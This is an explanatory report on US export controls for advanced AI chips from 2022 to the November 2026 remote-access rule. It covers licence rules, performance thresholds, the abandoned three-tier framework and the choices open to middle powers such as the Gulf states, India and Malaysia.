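# How US AI chip rules that rank countries affect the choices of middle powers

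## AI chips, export licences and the countries in the middle

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has required a licence to ship the most powerful artificial intelligence chips to certain countries. The first list covered China and Macau. In 2023 BIS added the Gulf states and Central Asia, among others. In January 2025 it announced a scheme that sorted all countries into three tiers, but it never enforced it. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A country's place in such a scheme affects how many chips its companies can get, how long they wait and what they must first promise the US government.

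### The chips and the reach of US law

An AI chip is a processor powerful enough to train or run large AI models. Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its numerical parameters, known as weights, to improve its outputs. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the most advanced models require large clusters of these chips, and leading developers have increased the computing power behind their biggest models by many orders of magnitude over a decade. Governments and cloud companies therefore compete to buy AI chips by the thousand.

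A handful of American designs dominate the AI chip market. Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 are the best known, and AMD sells rivals such as the MI325X. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, attributed the American position partly to weak competition. It said that Chinese factories got few usable advanced chips out of each batch, and that China was unlikely to export them because it could not make enough for itself. The paper also warned that this might not last.

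Nvidia designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving American ports would miss nearly all of them. BIS instead uses the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American software and machinery, so the rule covers practically every leading AI chip.

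BIS had used its powers in this way against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and against Russia in 2022 before applying them to AI chips, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). This leaves buyers in Riyadh or Warsaw with China as the only plausible source of top-end chips outside US control. Buying from China also carries some legal risk. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

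### How a licence works

An exporter with an order for AI chips first checks whether the chips are on the US control list, which puts the most powerful ones in category 3A090.a and servers containing them in a separate category. The exporter then checks whether the destination or the buyer triggers a licence requirement for that category. If so, the sale may still qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions. If no exception fits, the exporter must apply to BIS, which consults other departments before it decides.

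BIS publishes in advance how it will treat each kind of licence application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they start with neither presumption. Two countries can therefore face the same licence requirement but have very different chances of approval. The review policy can also change while the requirement stays the same. In January 2026, BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China. Earlier applications had faced a presumption of denial.

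The seller applies for the licence, but the rules still apply to the chip after delivery. A licence requirement covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, so a data centre in Dubai cannot freely resell its chips to a neighbour. The United States Studies Centre reports that the average processing time for BIS licences reached 38 days in 2023, but that average covers every kind of controlled good and is a poor guide to the wait for a large chip order from a government-backed buyer.

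BIS receives few applications for chip export licences. It expected its 2022 rule to bring in 1,700 a year and received fewer. When it widened the country list in 2023, it forecast only about 200 more. With so few applications, a decision on one large buyer can probably matter more to a country than the published presumption does.

### Counting computing power

Since 2023, BIS has used total processing performance (TPP) to separate AI chips from ordinary ones. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper critical of the controls, quotes the legal formula for TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the number of paired multiplications and additions a chip can do per second, in trillions. These pairs make up most of the computation in an AI model, and the formula multiplies by 2 because each pair counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number,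 and multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

The H100, for example, has 528 specialised cores that each perform 1,024 operations per clock tick, and its clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, according to the reference page *peak FLOPS*. That comes to about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. This figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so it already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula. Multiplying it by 16, the length of each number in bits, gives a TPP of about 15,800.

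A chip falls into category 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip. BIS added this measure in 2023 to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by buying many small, efficient chips instead. A second category, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

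TPP can also be added up across chips to describe a whole shipment or building. Dividing the total by 15,800 gives H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule applies to data centres providing more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents, to Chinese companies and others from arms-embargoed countries.

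The conversion is rough because total processing performance (TPP) measures arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Nvidia built a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US limits on sales to China. The US government restricted it anyway in April 2025, arguing that it could still significantly advance Chinese AI.

### From one country to a ranking

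US export law sorted countries into lettered Country Groups long before AI chips mattered. Group A includes members of the international agreements on arms and sensitive technology, with the most trusted partners in A:5 and A:6. Group D covers countries of concern, with a numbered column for each kind of concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several columns.

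The October 2022 rule made little use of these groups. It required licences to export AI chips, including the A100 and H100, to China and Macau. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which complied with the limits, for Chinese customers, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes.

A year later BIS tightened the technical limits and applied the licence requirement to more countries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November 2023, extended the requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. This covered Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other Gulf states because they were listed under missile technology, and Central Asian countries such as Kazakhstan because they were listed under national security. BIS said that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries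 and running data centres abroad, and that it wanted to obstruct diversion, the passing of controlled chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. It was most worried about countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI.

The same rule restricted companies by ownership as well as location. A company needs a licence for AI chips wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. So from late 2023 a German company could buy H100s freely, while the German subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence. A Saudi company also needed a licence, with a presumption of approval, but a Chinese-owned company in Saudi Arabia faced a presumption of denial. BIS created an exception for the weaker chips in 3A090.b. Exporters could ship these to most D:1 and D:4 countries without a licence or notice, but had to give 25 days' notice for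 sales to China.

Applying old country lists to AI chips produced some odd results. The UAE was a close US security partner, yet it was treated "on paper, like a serious diversion risk", according to Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026). Its D:4 listing dealt with missiles and drones and, for example, kept exporters from using a standing exception to show certain drones at Emirati trade fairs. From 2023 the same listing also governed the country's access to AI chips.

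In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, but kept the licence requirement for AI chips unless the buyer is an Emirati government agency or an approved company (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026).

BIS had already begun to judge buyers individually in October 2024, when it opened its validated end user programme to data centres. A data centre company that meets security conditions in advance can receive controlled chips under one general authorisation instead of needing a licence for each shipment, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. This gave companies in countries subject to licensing a way to earn better treatment than their country's status gave them.

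### Middle powers and their choices

Middle powers have the most at stake in these lists. They are states other than the United States and China that have enough money, a large enough market or a useful enough location to bargain over AI chips. The label has no fixed membership. Winter-Levy, who interviewed officials and analysts in places including Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh, uses "swing states" for countries such as India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Malaysia also fits the broader description as a place to build data centres, as does Poland as a sizeable market inside the European Union.

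A middle power that dislikes its rank, or fears losing it, has five main responses. It can align, accepting US conditions on security and on Chinese equipment in return for chips. It can hedge, keeping ties with both the United States and China to avoid depending on either. It can build at home, putting public money into its own chip industry. It can tolerate diversion by not looking closely at where imported chips go next. Or it can bargain, offering investment, energy or diplomatic support for better terms.

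Signs of several of these responses were visible by the end of 2024. Microsoft had made a large deal with G42, the UAE's leading technology company. Saudi Arabia, Winter-Levy reported, was expanding joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and had invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up. The responses also overlap. When the UAE protects American technology more strictly and then receives chips without licences, an outsider cannot easily tell how much of this reflects alignment and how much is a negotiated exchange.

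### Announced and enforced rankings

Anyone trying to learn how countries react to being ranked runs into the problem that some of the rankings never took effect.

| Rule | Countries or buyers affected | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China and Macau | Enforced since 2022 |
| October 2023 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for A:5 and A:6; D:5-headquartered firms everywhere | Enforced since 17 November 2023 |
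| October 2024 | Individual data centre companies in licensed countries | Voluntary route to approval |
| January 2025 framework | All countries, in three tiers | Compliance due 15 May 2025; never enforced |
| November 2026 | The D groups, five more countries, and data centres serving D:5-headquartered firms | In force since 19 November 2026 |

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the 2025 framework, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. It still required a licence to send top-end chips anywhere in the world, but in practice BIS went on requiring licences only for the countries and companies that the 2023 rule had covered.

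The mismatch confused people in the trade. According to Quartz (2026), it was unclear whether Chinese AI companies operating in places such as Malaysia needed licences. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that Chinese-headquartered firms still needed them outside China. Formal rescission came only with the November 2026 rule.

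The best evidence on how countries behave under a real licence requirement therefore comes from the Gulf, which has been subject to one since 2023. But the Gulf states are unusually rich in capital and energy, so their choices may not predict what Thailand or Poland would do. BIS also extended the controls partly because it was worried about countries with ties to Chinese AI, so if listed countries later deal more with Chinese firms, that would not show that the listing caused it. Saudi Arabia's Chinese ventures, for example, might be a reaction to American restrictions or part of the reason for them.

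India and Poland were both in the middle tier of the 2025 framework, but no company in either country ever bought a chip under its limits. Their governments' complaints show what they feared, and perhaps what they hoped to win by complaining, but not how either country would have behaved after two or three years of rationed supply. The November 2026 rule does impose a requirement on Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but at the start of December it was about two weeks old, and BIS was still taking public comments on it until 19 January 2027.

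## The 2025 framework and what each group of countries could buy

In its January 2025 framework, BIS extended the licence requirement for AI chips from the countries and companies covered by the 2023 rule to every country. It also set exceptions, quotas and review policies that varied by destination, and commentators grouped the destinations into three tiers.

BIS changed the rules for every country outside the bottom tier. Exporters who applied to ship to China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial, as did anyone selling to a company with a parent there.

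### The 18 allies

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The rest were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said that members had to have government measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and an ecosystem that would "enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" in ways that advanced the security and foreign policy interests they shared with the United States.

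It is hard to see how anyone would apply the ecosystem test. BIS restated it later in the same document, in a passage on model weights, but there the models only had to serve activities with significant economic benefits. BIS published no scores or thresholds and did not explain why any particular country had passed or failed. The list included only 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, and only ten of the European Union's 27.

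*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, suggested that the United States had an unwritten requirement that its partners' export rules and enforcement mirror its own. On this account, even a loyal ally could fall short if its institutions were too weak to guarantee compliance. That would explain why Poland and the Baltic states were left out of the top group, but BIS gave no country-by-country reasons to check this against.

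Companies in the top tier could buy as many chips as they liked without a licence, which the White House described as "no restrictions". Buyers still had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips outside the top tier without permission, and not to rent them to outside companies for training the most powerful models. Once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents, the seller had to send that certificate to BIS.

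As in the 2023 rule, ownership also counted. The German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception because its parent was outside the top tier, so its supplier would have had to apply for a licence. BIS's review policy was unclear on how to treat such an application, though the issue never arose in practice. One paragraph set a presumption of approval for sales within a top-tier country, but the next applied a country quota to sales to companies with middle-tier parents.

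### Four ways to buy in the middle tier

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 countries in the middle tier. Buyers in those countries had four routes to AI chips, each with its own limit.

The easiest way to buy chips was through an exception for small orders. Any buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. These purchases did not count towards national quotas. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company across all suppliers, so a conglomerate could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. BIS closed the exception to distributors, so the chips had to come straight from the exporter. Exporters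 had to notify BIS before any shipment of more than about 200 H100-equivalents.

The framework loosened the rules for some countries. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a licence for any AI chip since 2023, as CSIS noted, and could now make modest purchases without one. Countries such as India and Malaysia had faced no licence requirement, so every limit was new to them.

A buyer without special status who wanted more than the small-order exception allowed needed a licence. BIS would review the application against a country allocation of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100-equivalents, for 2025 through 2027 combined. It would presume approval until the country reached that total and then refuse. A country that used up its allocation in 2025 would therefore have waited until 2028 for more. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards the total, and chips that broke or left the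 country stopped counting. Every application had to include a purchase order or firm contract, and licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four. Both conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation without using it.

A government could as much as double its country's allocation by giving the United States security assurances. BIS created a list for countries that had done so, which was empty when published. The White House said these arrangements would bring a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts into line with American ones.

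Data centre companies could bypass the country allocation by becoming national validated end users. Each approved company had a quota of its own, which rose on a published schedule:

| Period | TPP per company per country | H100-equivalents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
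| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These figures are cumulative limits, so the 2027 quota included chips installed in earlier years. Each approved company had a separate quota for each country where it was approved. BIS set the quotas to keep these companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

The conditions for national status were demanding. A company had to show that it no longer depended on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from firms headquartered in China or the other embargoed countries. It had to follow American rules on investment in Chinese technology even if it was not American, report its joint ventures with Chinese firms, and give BIS a list of its customers twice a year. The security guidelines also covered the building, which could have no windows in the server core and needed either a round-the-clock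 guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

In one paragraph of the rule, BIS also made national status conditional on an arrangement between the company's government and Washington, though elsewhere it said only that it might seek such assurances. If either government later withdrew, BIS could revoke the local company's status and stop foreign cloud companies from using their own approvals in that country.

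The remaining route was through those foreign cloud companies. A company headquartered in the top tier could apply for universal status, a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, under the same security guidelines. BIS allowed these companies to install no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

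BIS also restricted what companies could do with the chips. A company with national or universal status needed permission to train a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) in a middle-tier country if the training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also needed permission to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered in a middle-tier country. No existing model had crossed that threshold when the rule came out, according to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). Running finished models for local customers remained legal. A company in the middle tier could therefore own 300,000 H100-equivalents and still need American permission to train a closed model at the frontier.

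### A worked example

In an imaginary middle-tier country at the end of 2027, the government has given no assurances. Ten universities and hospitals have each bought the maximum allowed under the small-order exception every year. One local data centre company has national status. Three American cloud companies have universal status, and each owns computing power around the world equal to that of a million H100s.

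| Route | Calculation | Ceiling in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 10 buyers × 1,700 × 3 years | 51,000 |
| Country allocation | Fixed for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National status | 1 company × 320,000 | 320,000 |
| Universal status | 3 companies × 7% of 1,000,000 | 210,000 |
| Total | | 631,000 |

The country allocation makes up 8 per cent of the total. Without the approved local company and the American cloud companies, the ceiling falls to 101,000, less than a sixth of its previous level, although the country remains in the same tier. BIS set a separate limit for each channel rather than an overall limit on the computing power a middle-tier country could hold, and it gave the highest limits to the channels it controlled most. The framework therefore regulated a country's choice of channel at least as much as the quantity it bought.

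A government that negotiated security assurances could add at most 50,000 H100-equivalents to its country allocation. Getting one local company approved could add 320,000, but only a company that had stopped relying on Chinese AI chips could be approved.

Unlike the fixed quotas, the percentage limits on cloud companies rise with the computing power a company owns. A company with a million H100-equivalents can place 250,000 in the middle tier. If it puts the maximum of 7 per cent, or 70,000, into each of three countries, it has 40,000 left for the rest of the tier. An American company must also keep at least 500,000 in the United States. When it builds another large data centre in Virginia, its allowance in Brazil goes up. The White House expected the 7 per cent share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, but a company would have to own nearly 2.9 million for its share to reach even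 200,000.

CSIS described how the rules would affect an independent data centre operator in the middle tier. Such an operator borrows heavily to build halls with the power supply and cooling that the newest chips need, and it must repay the loans whether or not the chips have arrived. Its application for national status has to pass four US government departments, and the halls stand empty while it waits. An American cloud company with universal status could fill them much sooner, so the operator leases the space to that company. CSIS expected customers to stay with the American company because moving data, software and trained staff to another provider such as Huawei would cost too much. However, the 7 per cent limit would have restricted some of these leases. CSIS thought that the American software company Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, would probably exceed it.

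### No published way up, and one quota for all

Under the framework, a middle-tier country could double its chip cap by aligning with US chip controls but had no pathway into the top tier, according to *Silent Saboteurs*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen 2025). The legal text supports this. BIS kept two lists in the same supplement, one of top-tier countries and one of countries with raised allocations, and a country could use security assurances to get onto only the second.

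BIS could promote a country by publishing a new rule, but governments had no form to file, no timetable and no usable standard to meet. The two membership tests might have served as a standard if BIS had said which measures against diversion were sufficient. Without that guidance, a finance minister deciding whether to pay for better customs inspections could not know whether they would change the country's rank.

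Only a company headquartered in a top-tier country could hold universal status. A cloud company from India or Poland that met every security guideline could still get only national status, and it needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build data centers.

BIS also gave every middle-tier country the same allocation, whatever its size. India has about a thousand times as many people as Estonia, but both would have received 50,000 H100-equivalents. The allocation stayed fixed over time, whereas the quota for a company with national status grew eightfold between the start of 2025 and 2027.

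CSIS showed that a flat allocation covers fewer chips as they improve. The computing power of 50,000 H100s equals that of about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of the later GB300s. If hardware kept improving at its recent pace, it would equal that of only about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The country would have the same computing power in each case, but it would fall behind countries without a cap. That matters much more to a government that wants to train large models than to one that wants chips for its hospitals and banks.

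### The government's reasons

BIS had based the 2022 and 2023 controls on the worry that even a few chips could help the military and intelligence services of particular countries. The 2025 rule focused on quantity, on the reasoning that if only large clusters can train the most dangerous models, the government can let small orders through and concentrate on big ones wherever they go.

To justify a licence requirement that covered friendly countries too, BIS also argued that exporting chips always carried some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer was a vetted company in an allied country. A worldwide requirement would let it attach conditions to any sale, including the sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms that had worried it in 2023. BIS still wanted to allow exports because it expected foreign companies to find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and because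 American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. The country allocations were supposed to limit diversion while giving companies a reason to seek validated status.

Experience with the Gulf licences also shaped the design. Officials spent months on a single deal, according to the Carnegie Endowment, in which the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft in return for Nvidia chips. The Biden administration liked the result but thought the method was too slow to repeat country by country. It wanted a standard approval process with trusted cloud companies as gatekeepers.

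Goujon and colleagues inferred a more ambitious aim, to make the rest of the world dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. BIS did not state this aim, but the White House said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and the requirement to give up Chinese AI chips in return for national status fits the inference.

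### The argument over the design

Brookings criticized the framework ten days after its release as a form of central planning. It argued that the US government would create an artificial scarcity of chips in some 150 countries and then choose a few American companies to distribute the limited supply. These companies would grow close to their regulators and press for rules that kept newcomers out. Each could place at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power in these countries, and at most 7 per cent in any one. Each would therefore concentrate on roughly three big markets, such as India and Brazil, and most other countries would get little. Brookings expected the neglected countries to build supply chains free of American technology, some with Chinese help.

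Parts of this critique overstate the limits. Brookings discussed the universal and national statuses but left out the small-order exception and the country allocation, which together would have let any middle-tier country import tens of thousands of H100-equivalents without either status. The percentage limits applied to chips that a cloud company owned and installed, not to Nvidia's sales to other buyers. Customers in a country without a data centre could still rent computing power from one elsewhere. The critique is stronger on newcomers. A large cloud company already has the security staff and compliance systems that the guidelines required, as CSIS also observed, but a start-up in Jakarta would have had to build them from nothing.

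The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in April 2025 that the country cap would have the "perverse effect" of pushing buyers towards non-American products even when they were inferior, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The association also feared that, combined with a separate rule on chip factories, the same silicon could count against several countries' caps as it moved through production. BIS had exempted chips sent to private companies for manufacture or storage from the caps, which should have reduced the problem.

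Nvidia and Oracle, which stood to lose sales, lobbied hard against the rule, and Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Their main argument was that buyers who found American conditions too onerous would turn to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Biden administration officials replied that China could not yet export AI chips in large numbers, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2025 that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its advanced AI chips. Forecasts cited by CSIS put China's output of Huawei AI chips at 1.8 million by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million AI chips that American companies would install at home. The dispute was therefore largely about how soon China would have chips to spare for export. If that took several years, the United States could impose conditions in the meantime, though the companies' objection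 would grow stronger as Chinese output rose.

CSIS worried instead that middle-tier countries would drift away from the United States without joining China. They might pool their resources, design simpler chips for particular industries and build on freely available Chinese models. The resulting technology base would be worse than the American one but good enough, and outside Washington's control. CSIS admitted that this would take years and that the open chip designs the project might rely on were at an early stage. It also thought the Trump administration would probably embrace and expand the framework, which proved wrong.

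Defenders of the framework pointed out that it would have changed little in most places. More than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the top tier, according to figures that CSIS took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The shares BIS demanded of American cloud companies were therefore close to the existing distribution. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that the limits would mainly affect the few countries able and willing to build very large data centres. CSIS accepted the numbers but thought they did not account for the insult, since forbidding a country to try is quite different from telling it that it was never going to win.

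Some of the framework's supporters wanted a simpler version. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, by the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), agreed that control over chips was the most promising way to steer AI towards America and its allies. But it criticized enforcement, since smugglers were still getting large numbers of chips into China. IAPS proposed strict import limits for any country, including allies, that failed to uphold US controls, and technology to verify where chips are. A country's access would then depend on its conduct, whereas BIS had given 18 listed allies nearly free access.

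Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) proposed the most detailed repairs, a week before the compliance date. It recommended keeping the tiers on the grounds that the alternatives were worse. If Washington controlled only the known smuggling centres, smugglers would move to new ones. If it negotiated with each country separately, it would face dozens of talks and thousands of licensing decisions that the departments lacked the staff to handle. By comparison, BIS had estimated that the framework would add about 800 submissions to its workload.

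They proposed admitting Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole European Union to the top tier and giving India a larger allocation. They also wanted to drop the 7 per cent limit, arguing that the 25 per cent limit and the security guidelines already served its purpose. But they wanted a stricter limit on small orders, about 300 H100-equivalents instead of 1,700, because they thought a smuggler could set up many shell companies and buy 1,700 through each. The framework did count purchases by ultimate parent, so the smuggler would have had to hide who owned the shells. They proposed doubling the new limit every year for three years to keep up with better chips, which would have raised it to 2,400, above the original limit.

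They also wanted the government to tell countries, including those in the middle tier, that they could move up. But they advised against specifying exactly which reforms would earn promotion, because a vague offer leaves Washington more room to bargain.

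## Bilateral deals and the licence rule of November 2026

When BIS abandoned the 2025 framework on 13 May 2025, it said the framework would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The complaint was more about status than the number of chips, since few countries would ever have reached their limits, according to the Carnegie Endowment. BIS promised a replacement, which came eighteen months later.

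### Deals in place of tiers

President Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and American and Gulf companies presented large data centre projects during the trip. Over the next year Washington settled chip access for the Gulf in separate talks, where it considered investment pledges and security promises as well as the published review policy, so a government could no longer look up its level of access on a list.

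The change mattered most to countries that already needed licences. India and Poland could keep buying AI chips without a licence. They had no quota to negotiate away but also no assurance about the replacement rule.

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages of chips, data centres, AI models, security measures and applications. Each group had to name the countries or regions it wanted to sell to, and the government would support the winners with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The packages still had to comply with export controls, so countries that had needed a licence still did. Because American companies chose which markets to propose, a middle power could try to make itself attractive to them but could not apply for a rank through the programme.

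In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. These nine countries come from two tiers of the 2025 framework, which had put Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia in the top tier and the other five in the middle.

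The Pax Silica declaration is a political statement, and signing it does not change a country's licence requirements. Qatar still needed licences for AI chips after it joined. Singapore did not need them when it signed, but has needed them since November 2026. Membership may help a government get a hearing in Washington, but it has not protected a country's place in the ranking.

### Easier terms for China, and a draft that Washington withdrew

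While Washington was bargaining with middle-ranked countries, it loosened the terms for China, which had been at the bottom of every earlier ranking. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He wanted the United States to receive 25 per cent of the proceeds.

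BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limited the new case-by-case review to chips with a memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read stored data, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Chips at or above that limit stayed under the old presumption of denial. Sellers had to certify, among other things, that their shipments to China would not exceed half of what they sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

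Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff at the same time. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the licensing change. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxed the chips as imports. An H200 made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer has to enter the United States for testing, and the importer pays the tariff then. Chips for use in American data centres are exempt. A buyer in India whose H200s come straight from Taiwan pays no tariff because the chips never enter the United States.

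The new policy applied only to shipments from the United States to China and Macau. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies located anywhere else. From January 2026 a Chinese developer could therefore expect a more favourable licence review for an H200 order delivered to Shanghai than for the same order delivered to its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

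But a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia by renting them instead of owning them. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So if a Chinese company rented chips that a Malaysian company had bought, the remote access itself needed no licence. Countries with cheap land and power could build a business renting chips to Chinese companies.

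In early 2026 the Commerce Department also drafted a successor to the 2025 framework. Reuters, which saw the document, reported in March that officials were considering whether to require foreign governments to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 chips or more. Smaller orders would have faced lighter checks. Because the draft set requirements by order size and had no standing list of favoured allies, rich countries could have qualified for the largest orders by investing, which poorer countries could not afford to do. Poland, for instance, would have found it much harder than Saudi Arabia to match a huge chip order with investment in the United States.

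The department withdrew the draft in mid-March, about a week after the reports. It said it was still discussing how to formalise the approach it had used in its Middle East agreements. The withdrawal left middle powers without a published standard for large orders for another eight months, though they knew that investment in the United States was one of the conditions officials were considering.

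### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released the eventual replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026 and put it into force on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI because an executive order requires agencies to do so.

Exporters now need a licence to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them from one company to another inside those countries. The five join the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that the 2023 rule covered. BIS described no minimum quantity, so a university in Bandung that wants a few dozen chips appears to need a licence. The 2025 framework would have let it buy up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without one.

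BIS exempted companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States. The party shipping the chips must report these sales, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German competitor has to apply for one. The 2025 framework had let companies from all top-tier allies apply for universal status, but the November exemption covers only American firms.

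The other main control covers rented computing power. A supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to ask. BIS expects suppliers and data centres to check who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

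That threshold of about 760 H100s equals roughly 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or fewer than three of its 72-chip racks. It is less than half of the yearly small-order allowance in the 2025 framework. Running nonstop at full speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which the framework began to restrict the training of closed models. The control therefore covers far more than the training of frontier models, and BIS says the running of advanced models is also a concern.

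An operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites networked to share work and copy data as a single system. The control also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and later rents a large share to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS also removed the usual exemption from US export law for foreign-made products with little American content.

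BIS left one large use of computing power outside the control, the commercial recommender systems that choose which products or videos a user sees. Data centres may run these systems for Chinese firms without a licence. The exception could be hard to police, because a social media company can rank videos and train a language model on the same chips at different times. The data centre's owner would have to know which its customer was doing.

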